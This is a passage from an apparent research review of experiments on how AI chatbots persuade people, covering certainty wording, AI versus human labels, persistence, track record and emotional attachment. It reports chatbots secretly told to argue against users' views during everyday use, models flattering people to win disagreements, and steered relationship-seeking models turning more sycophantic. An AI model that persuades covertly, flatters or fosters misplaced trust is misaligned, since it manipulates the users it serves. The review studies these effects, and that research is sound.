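| Persuader argued for | Claude | Human | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 15.1 points lower when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 7.8 points lower when a human did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders had, although its overall lead over them could have been due to chance.

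To find out why Claude did better, the researchers counted three kinds of words. Hedges, such as "maybe", express caution. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree, and maximizers, such as "completely", the highest. Relative to message length, Claude used more maximizers than people did, but fewer boosters and hedges. Quiz takers whose persuaders used more maximizers also complied more often. In a model that included all three kinds of words, message length and emotional tone, maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead. Hedges and boosters had no detectable role. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people about 14. The estimated contribution of length was larger than that of maximizers, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

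The experiment randomly assigned the persuader but not how often the persuader wrote "absolutely", so this analysis is correlational. A persuader may write more emphatically because the argument is good, or reply "Absolutely!" to someone who has just changed their mind. Liu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that word counts ignore context and that maximizers may be a proxy for something unmeasured. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

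### Experts who sounded surer than the AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the same three kinds of words in their contest between AI and expert humans. This time the AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its persuasive advantage. Greater use of words like "absolutely" therefore can't be the general reason AI out-persuades people.

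The two contests differed in ways that might explain the conflict. A quiz taker who doesn't know the answer and reads only a sentence or two from a partner has little to judge by except how sure the partner sounds, while someone who hears dozens of claims about housing policy has much more to judge by.

But word counts are also a poor measure of how certain a message sounds. "The policy has saved the state money" contains no intensifier, yet it expresses no doubt. A persuader who uses few hedges and few intensifiers presumably writes many sentences like this. Readers may even prefer such sentences, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely more on plain answers than on answers marked as certain. The AI in the expert contest may therefore have sounded very certain, and adjusting for the three kinds of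 words would not have removed the effect of that certainty.

### Changing only the certainty words

Experiments that randomize the wording avoid these problems. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture and a description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers then randomized the certainty of each text by changing single words and phrases, using "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version, for example, and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one. They checked that the changes hadn't affected surface features such as length.

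| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. That may be slightly too specific, because the percentages in the table appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. People reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed explanations, depending on the kind of error, and in 15.5% of the sound ones. Only an average over both comes close to the table's figures. Confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, whether or not the explanation contained one.

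The flat trust ratings don't rule out an effect of confident wording on trust. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99, and those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12. If confident wording made one more person in ten miss an error, and missing it raised their trust by the full 1.13 points, average trust would rise by only about 0.11 points (0.1 × 1.13). With some 270 people per wording, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 points or more. Confident wording could therefore lead more people to miss errors, and to trust the model more than it deserves, without a detectable change in average trust.

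These participants judged an explanation, and nobody tried to change a view they already held. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing persuasion. In that study, 304 people rated 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading a message from an AI. The message was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and it contained either one fact or several facts with more sources and statistics. Every participant saw all six combinations.

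Compared with hedged messages, plain messages moved people an estimated 5.8 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and emphatic messages moved them 3.4 points further. Plain messages also roughly doubled the odds that someone changed sides, while emphatic ones had no detectable effect on those odds. Adding detail moved people 3.7 points further and more than doubled the odds of changing sides. The effect of certainty did not detectably depend on the amount of detail.

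Plain messages moved readers 2.4 points more than emphatic ones. The difference is only about twice the standard error, so emphasis may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The advantage of plain messages over hedged ones is clearer but harder to interpret. The researchers told the model to keep the content the same, yet its hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which takes back part of the answer. In the factual half of the study, where the AI was always right, one hedged reply said only that the 2016 Olympics "might be" in Rio. Hedged messages were probably less persuasive to some readers because they made weaker claims.

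No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to randomize certainty in a persuasive chat of several turns. The closest work, by Wu and colleagues, used single messages. A chat could produce different results because people can object, and the chatbot then either stays certain or backs down.

### When a hedge is part of the content

Certainty is useful information if a speaker sounds sure more often when right than when wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

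odds of being right, given a sure tone = odds of being right × P(sure tone | right) / P(sure tone | wrong)

Rathi and colleagues had models from 2024 answer exam questions and add a phrase expressing how certain the answer was. In English, GPT-4o got about 81% of the questions right overall and 89% of those it answered in the strongest terms. The odds of a right answer therefore rose from about 4.3 to 8.1, a ratio of nearly 2, when it used the strongest terms. For two Llama models, accuracy was about the same whatever phrase they used, so the ratio was close to 1 and a listener would have done best to ignore their tone.

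The ratio can also be 1 for a well-informed model instructed to persuade. In the quiz, Claude was assigned at random to argue for a right or wrong answer. If it sounded equally sure either way, quiz takers couldn't use its confidence to judge whether the answer was right. People can learn to discount such a persuader, though in the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* they did so only when they were told the correct answers along the way.

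A hedge that reflects real doubt is part of an argument's content. If the evidence is mixed, deleting "probably" from "the policy probably saved money" turns an accurate sentence into an overstatement. Researchers sometimes treat such hedges as style. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite answers with suitable hedges, and the prompt instructs it to preserve the meaning because "we are only adjusting the tone". But the paper also assigns each hedge a range of confidence levels that a reader would infer from it. If readers infer those levels, adding a hedge changes what they learn from the answer.

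Other hedges express only politeness, so they are part of the delivery. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a polite person can write without feeling any doubt. Hedging conventions also vary between languages. In the experiments of Rathi and colleagues, 59% of GPT-4o's certainty phrases in Japanese were weak ones like "I think", while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong. Bilingual participants were also more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than its English translation. An instruction to hedge may therefore change the content in one language and little more than the politeness in another.

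Hedges help readers most when they match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment using only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

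A similar comparison would work in a persuasive chat. Experts would judge which of the chatbot's claims are doubtful. One version would state every claim plainly, a second would hedge the doubtful claims, and a third would put the same number of hedges on claims chosen at random. Participants would rate how much they believe individual claims and give their view of the policy. If hedges work only by making the chatbot sound unsure, the second and third versions should have the same effects. If people use hedges to judge which claims are doubtful, those who get the second version should believe the doubtful claims less and the sound ones more than those who get the third.

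## Who the listener believes is speaking

Adding a hedge can change what a message claims. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the speaker's label. They have one model write every reply, then tell some participants that the speaker is an AI and others that it is a person. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) instead compared real people with a bot, so the speaker and the label changed together.

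In a live chat, the label can still change the content indirectly, just as a warmer tone can. If people raise more objections when they think they are talking to a human, the model will devote more of its replies to answering them.

Researchers who ask people afterwards whom they thought they were talking to, instead of assigning the label at random, can't tell whether that belief affected persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their debate opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. They may have moved because they thought it was an AI, or they may have guessed it was an AI because it argued so well.

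### An AI or an expert

Boissin, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people over two rounds of chat. 506 of them had described a conspiracy theory they believed, and 449 had described another belief that most experts reject. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a neutral or a human-like tone. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the tone nor who participants thought they were talking to made a detectable difference, alone or in combination.

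The experiment could still have missed a fairly large effect. Its margin of error for the difference between the two kinds of belief was plus or minus 2.4 points, and the margin for the label should be similar if the groups were about equal in size. The reported significance tests imply that the measured difference between the labels was below about 1.4 points. Either label could therefore have had an advantage of up to about 4 points, which is half the average effect of the chat.

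Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favours a model without the label or tone by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms for the label, the tone and their interactions. If the evidence was spread evenly over the six terms, it was only about 9 to 1 against each.

Some participants also didn't believe the label. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

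### A human advantage on COVID

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar design and got a different result. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each person against a conspiracy theory that person believed. They labelled the speaker as either an AI or a human, who was described as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in a human-like tone under both labels.

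Confidence fell by about 13 points under the human label and 7.1 under the AI label, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2). The researchers had expected the AI label to produce the larger drop. In a control group that discussed the fire department, confidence rose by 0.8 points.

That lead is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human group, for doubting that they had talked to a human, but kept equally suspicious people in the AI group. With them included, the lead would have been about 4 points if the 87 had moved only as much as the AI group, and less than 2 if they hadn't moved at all. The researchers also slowed the software down in the human group to make the label believable, which may have added to the lead because slower answers can seem more thoughtful, as Tan and colleagues found.

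So the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. A human advantage of about 3 points would be compatible with both.

### Arguing back

Another possibility is that people argue less with an AI and are more persuaded as a result. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments by Tomaino and Jung that support this. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They thought they were talking to either a chatbot or another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and argued against their initial position. Those who thought it was a chatbot disagreed less openly, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much this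 matters compared with, say, the number of claims.

The proposed explanation is that people don't bother to argue with an AI because it seems pointless. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

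Three variations on the experiment fit the explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI label's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they couldn't answer, the advantage disappeared.

This is better evidence than a mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the conditions instead of only measuring how much people argued. However, each variation changed something else too. An AI that can change its mind may also seem less sure of its facts. The one-way message is a more serious problem because it also stops the model from responding. Someone who writes that it's easier to get motivated in the morning will get a rebuttal about motivation, while someone who just listens may get a new argument for the evening. New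 arguments may persuade better than rebuttals. A one-way message removes this difference in content along with the arguing, so the advantage should disappear whichever one caused it.

Beliefs about an AI can also make people argue with it more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added a photo of OpenAI founder Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

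Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. The strongest warning also led people to write and argue more, but did not make them detectably more dismissive. Arguing again accompanied resistance to persuasion, but the warning also lowered trust in AI, which could have reduced persuasion directly.

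### Labels on written messages

With a single written message, everyone reads the same text, so replies can't diverge. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

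Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, though the experiment had no control group to show how much it would have risen anyway. With the AI label, support rose 1.0 point less than with the human label (interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more) and 0.1 points more than with no label (1.7 less to 2.0 more). About nine in ten people believed the label they saw. The comparison with no label matters most for a law that would require AI labels, and it rules out all but a small reduction in persuasion.

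Other researchers have found that labels matter, but they measured outcomes such as receptiveness and judged persuasiveness rather than changes of view. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which Lu and Tormala found that people were more receptive to an opposing political message, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had written it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the human was an expert.

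### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human | Could people reply? | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | Expert | Yes | No detectable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee | Yes | Human |
| Tomaino and Jung | Matters of opinion, such as when to exercise | Another participant | Yes | AI |
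| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-discussed policies | Policy expert | No | No detectable difference |

The strength of people's earlier beliefs doesn't explain this pattern. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* suggests that the source usually matters less to people with strong attitudes, because they accept or reject information based on whether it fits what they already think. If so, the label should have mattered most for the little-discussed policies, which Gallegos and colleagues chose because few people have firm views on them. But it made no detectable difference for those policies, and it made a large difference among people who believed COVID conspiracy theories.

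The difference between facts and tastes is a more promising explanation. No evidence can settle when it is best for someone to exercise, so the reasons people think of for themselves matter a great deal. In a chat about a conspiracy theory, the model presents evidence that most people can't answer, whoever they think is speaking. People also don't seem to have argued less with the AI in those chats. Participants in Boissin and colleagues' experiment used words that connect arguments about equally often under both labels. Those in the COVID experiment reported slightly more counterarguing (thinking of objections) with the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If people argue equally under both labels, Tomaino and Jung's explanation predicts no advantage for the AI.

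The kind of human the label describes may also matter. People might expect an expert to be as hard to persuade as an AI, and so argue little with either. That would fit the result of Boissin and colleagues, but it can't explain why a supposed student or trainee was more persuasive than the AI on COVID. There, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less of a threat to their freedom to decide. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have become warier of AI, especially on personal matters such as health. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang also found that an AI label made health messages less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

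The chance to reply can't fully explain the conflicting results either. The AI label may have made no difference for written policy messages because people couldn't reply to them, but people could reply in both conspiracy experiments, and the AI label had no advantage in either. The difference in topic seems the most likely reason for the conflict, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

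### A test of the counterarguing explanation

A proper test has to randomize whether participants must argue back, as well as whether the persuader is labeled as an AI. Under each label, half the participants would reply as they liked, and the other half would have to defend their own view in every reply. The researchers would write the persuader's messages in advance and show them to everyone in the same order, so that objections couldn't change the content. This should be feasible for a question like when to exercise, where the researchers can anticipate most objections.

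| Reason for the AI label's advantage | People reply as they like | Everyone argues back |
|---|---|---|
| People argue less with an AI | Advantage | No advantage |
| The model's replies differ between labels | No advantage | No advantage |
| People find an AI more credible | Advantage | Advantage |

If the advantage is 4 points when people reply as they like and disappears when everyone argues, a study would need about 1,760 people to detect the change under the assumptions used earlier. The analysis should include everyone who doubts the label, since leaving them out makes the groups less comparable.

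To find out why people argue less with an AI, researchers would also have to vary the speaker's persuadability separately from the AI or human label. Tomaino and Jung described an AI that could change its mind, but researchers still need to test a person who can't, such as a spokesperson assigned to defend a position. If people argue less because they think they can't win, they should argue as little with the spokesperson as with an ordinary chatbot.

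## Persistence: more turns, repeated contact and track record

If people argue less with an AI because they expect it never to give in, a chatbot that never gives in might be more persuasive. A chatbot can persist by refusing to concede, by keeping a conversation going for many turns, or by returning to a subject over several weeks.

All three kinds of persistence usually add arguments as well as attempts. In the tuition chat, the chatbot answered each new doubt with more reasons. A chatbot that returns to a subject a week later will probably include something new in its message. One that refuses to concede still has to answer the objection, and researchers who want it to hold firm usually also want it to stay interesting. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for example, Jones, Wong and colleagues told a model never to change its answer, but also not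 to keep repeating its initial points. If a more persistent chatbot persuades more people, the extra arguments may be the reason.

### More turns in one conversation

Participants usually decide how long to talk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let them stop after any number of turns from two to ten. Someone who is convinced after three turns may leave, while someone who disagrees may stay for all ten, so long chats could look less persuasive even if every turn helped. Jones and colleagues found that longer conversations were slightly less persuasive in one experiment and found no relationship in two others. For the same reason, these results don't show what an extra turn does.

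It helps to measure opinions during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked them to rate their agreement after each of its messages. They sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 ended up only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on a 0–100 scale. The other 40 ended up about 44 points closer, after moving further early on and then drifting partly back. Later messages therefore seem to have added little, even though they presumably contained new arguments. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that a single tailored message kept most of a full dialogue's effect. However, rating a statement after every message may make people reluctant to change their answer again, and Moore and colleagues didn't randomly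 assign people to shorter and longer conversations.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models kept gaining over six turns, while weaker ones levelled off sooner and smaller ones sometimes repeated similar arguments. The paper suggests that the stronger models were accumulating evidence. If so, the extra turns helped because they added new content. However, the listeners were simulated and an AI judge scored the results.

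### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot keeps returning to a subject for weeks. They built a chatbot using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against the views of 1,422 of them on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only when the conversation touched on something related, such as jobs or taxes, and then at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.

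Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The remaining 1,106 also used the ordinary chatbot and then had a conversation about autumn.

The eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 point on a 0–100 scale and barely distinguishable from zero. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. But openness was only one of several differences between the two.

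| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who met the subject | 60% | Everyone |
| Conversations on the subject per person | 2.2 on average | 1 |
| Words about basic income per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |
| Time between argument and survey | Up to eight weeks | None |

At 54 words each, 2.2 conversations add up to about 120 words over eight weeks, little more than half of what people read in the single open chat. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even though the researchers chose it because it is easy to bring up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Some mentions weren't persuasive, since the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits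 before arguing against it. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

The rarity of these conversations explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, the covert instruction raised the share who received such an argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who received the argument because of it, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Some of the remaining gap may be due to timing. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the same calculation gives 0.14. This group depends on what people chose to talk about, so the higher figure is only suggestive. The rest of the gap may arise because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

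Secrecy doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had secretly told it to argue to half the participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further toward the positive view than the balanced version did, five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income. The subject and the comparison group were different, but this chatbot could make its whole case without revealing its aim.

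Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert arguments' effect built up with repetition. The researchers also used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of participants with the most predicted openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but there was no sign that their views had moved further. If each persuasive conversation added the same amount, the average effect implies about 0.03 standard deviations per conversation, so the top third should have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third. The margin of error was too wide to rule out a difference that small, so the test can't settle whether repetition strengthened the effect.

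Raising the subject more often could also drive users away. Even these rare remarks made people slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Exposure was much heavier in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), where 770 Italians each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model in four weekly sessions of ten turns. The researchers told the model to write about 100 words per reply and never let the user change the subject, so each person read roughly 4,000 words on their topic. But this study can't isolate the effect of repetition either, because everyone had the same number of sessions and the model wrote new replies each time.

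### A record of being right or wrong

Repeated contact also lets people form an opinion of the speaker. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions in every version of the experiment. It is less clear whether such judgments reflect how reliable a chatbot has been.

Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered each again. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each discussion.

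The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth discussion. In the first two experiments, that discussion was about a question they were unsure of. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor had to talk them out of a correct answer. In the fourth, they were usually confident in their answer, which could be right or wrong.

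| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

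When people got feedback, they relied much more on an advisor that had been right than on one that had been wrong. When they got no feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of them out of an answer they were sure of. That was 10 points more than for the advisor that had been right, but the difference could be due to chance.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. When they disagreed with the model in the first four discussions of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet rejecting a false answer didn't make them more sceptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

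A good record added less than a bad one took away, because people trusted the AI from the start. GPT-5 won 83% of its first disagreements and 90% of those after four correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance. The comparison is slightly unfair, since GPT-5 was assigned the true answer in about three-quarters of those first discussions but only half of the last ones. Among people whose advisor had been right half the time, it won 74%, and the difference between that and 90% was just statistically significant. All five discussions took place in one session, on questions that few people care about, so trust could develop differently over months of real use.

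The one-line hints are the cleanest test of track record because they only stated the answer, so a good record couldn't improve their arguments. In the conversations, a model that had won four arguments might write differently in the fifth, because it had access to the earlier conversations and could refer back to them. People who received feedback still followed the hints 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one. The odds of following a hint were therefore about 5 times as high after a good record, compared with about 8 times for the conversations, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the two ratios. Conversation made the advisor more persuasive overall, but there is little sign that it increased the effect of a good record.

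Human advisors gained almost nothing from a good record. Across all discussions in the fourth experiment, people adopted a human advisor's answer 65% of the time and GPT-5's 83% of the time. Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a human or GPT-5, though nearly all of those with GPT-5 guessed correctly. The arguments also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker's identity. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. A bad explanation may cancel out the credit an advisor gets for having been right before.

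Jones and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations and looked for those associated with success. After adjusting for the model's other tactics and the participant's resistance, flattery, such as praising the participant's reasoning, had the strongest association. With the same adjustments, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high when the model flattered. A model may flatter people because they have started to agree, so the researchers also examined its first message alone, and the odds ratio was 2.5. But they didn't randomize flattery, and someone whose opening remark is easy to praise may also be easier to persuade. Flattery isn't necessary for success, since GPT-5 flattered in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

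### Refusing to concede

When people disagreed with a model at the start, it persuaded them of its original answer 71% of the time if it held firm and 8% of the time if it conceded. This gap is a poor measure of how much holding firm helped, because a model that conceded was then arguing for the other answer.

The models also made all but one of their concessions while defending a false answer, and almost half of the concessions concerned a single question. It describes a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and a model that has to defend day 5 soon has trouble making the arithmetic work. So in conversations where the model held firm, it often had better arguments or met less resistance.

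Models differ in how readily they concede. On the questions also used with GPT-5, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, and human advisors conceded in 6.4% of theirs.

### Repeating the same arguments

No published experiment seems to fix a chatbot's arguments and vary only how many times it makes them. The closest evidence comes from research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable when you have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the first such experiment, from 1977, in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one.

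Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. Most of these studies used only a few repetitions, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people the same trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

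So repetition can persuade without new content, at least when people have little reason to doubt a statement. It may be less effective for a chatbot arguing for a political position. Studies of repetition usually use statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, and repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible ones more believable. Participants also usually have no one to argue with. A person who has already rejected an argument may find it irritating after several repetitions, or may remember their objection.

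A chatbot experiment could run for four weeks, with one scripted conversation a week. The researchers would write 24 arguments about a policy and randomly choose six for the final week.

| Group | Weeks 1–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated chat | Unrelated chat |
| One attempt | Unrelated chat | The six arguments |
| Same arguments repeated | The same six each week, reworded | The six arguments |
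| New arguments each week | Six others each week | The six arguments |

All three persuasion groups would read the same arguments just before the survey, so timing couldn't explain any difference between them. Comparing repeated arguments with one attempt would show the effect of repetition, and comparing new arguments with repeated ones would show what the extra content adds. If participants objected, the chatbot could only restate one of that week's arguments. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would take about 3,500 people in total, or about 5,000 if ratings a month apart correlate at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

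The same experiment could test the effect of refusing to concede. In the final week, the chatbot would answer every participant's last objection by restating an argument. For a random half of the participants, it would add that it hadn't changed its mind.

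## Perceived devotion and attachment

Perceived devotion is the listener's belief that the AI cares about them in particular and is committed to them. A chatbot that asks every week how the user's mother is doing may seem devoted, while one that returns every week to the same argument may seem stubborn. Warmth, by contrast, is a quality of tone that a stranger could recognize in a single message. A hotel receptionist can be warm to every guest without making anyone feel singled out, and a gruff grandfather can be devoted without sounding warm. Because devotion is a matter of motives, people usually infer it from behavior over weeks or months. The greetings and compliments in short experiments on warmth are therefore unlikely to produce it.

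Perceived devotion could affect persuasion because it gives people a reason to trust the speaker. Someone who is sure that a friend wants the best for them doesn't need to wonder what the friend gains by recommending a pension or a policy. That trust is sensible if the friend does care, but many companion apps earn more the longer people stay, so a user who trusts one for the same reason may be relying on a false belief. An experiment that varies only whether an AI claims to be devoted may not change how devoted people think it is, because they may not believe the claim.

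### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports the largest experiment on attachment to AI. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a second survey five weeks later. The researchers randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, whether the model remembered earlier chats, and which of five levels it was set to, from relationship-avoiding to relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows signs of being invested in the user.

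They set the level by steering, but where Feldman and colleagues turned up a feature they had found inside a model, Kirk and colleagues trained a new adjustment for the purpose. Their training set had 15,896 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same prompt. They used it to find a list of numbers, v, such that adding it to the model's internal activity made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. During the chats, the software changed the activity h at layer 31 to

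h′ = h + λv

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaved as usual.

Steering is harder for users to override than a prompt. In simulated chats, asking a prompted model to behave more like a tool lowered its relationship-seeking score by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. Similar requests changed a steered model's score by less than 0.25 points, though that test used stronger steering (λ = ±1.5) than the main experiment. A check with 297 people found that higher steering levels seemed more relationship-seeking and no less coherent. However, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the relationship-seeking versions probably also agreed with people more, an unintended change in content.

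The table shows differences in average ratings over the four weeks, in points on 0–100 scales. The first column of figures compares the two relationship-seeking levels with the two relationship-avoiding ones, and the second compares personal topics with policy topics. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus avoiding | Personal minus policy topics |
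|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9* |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
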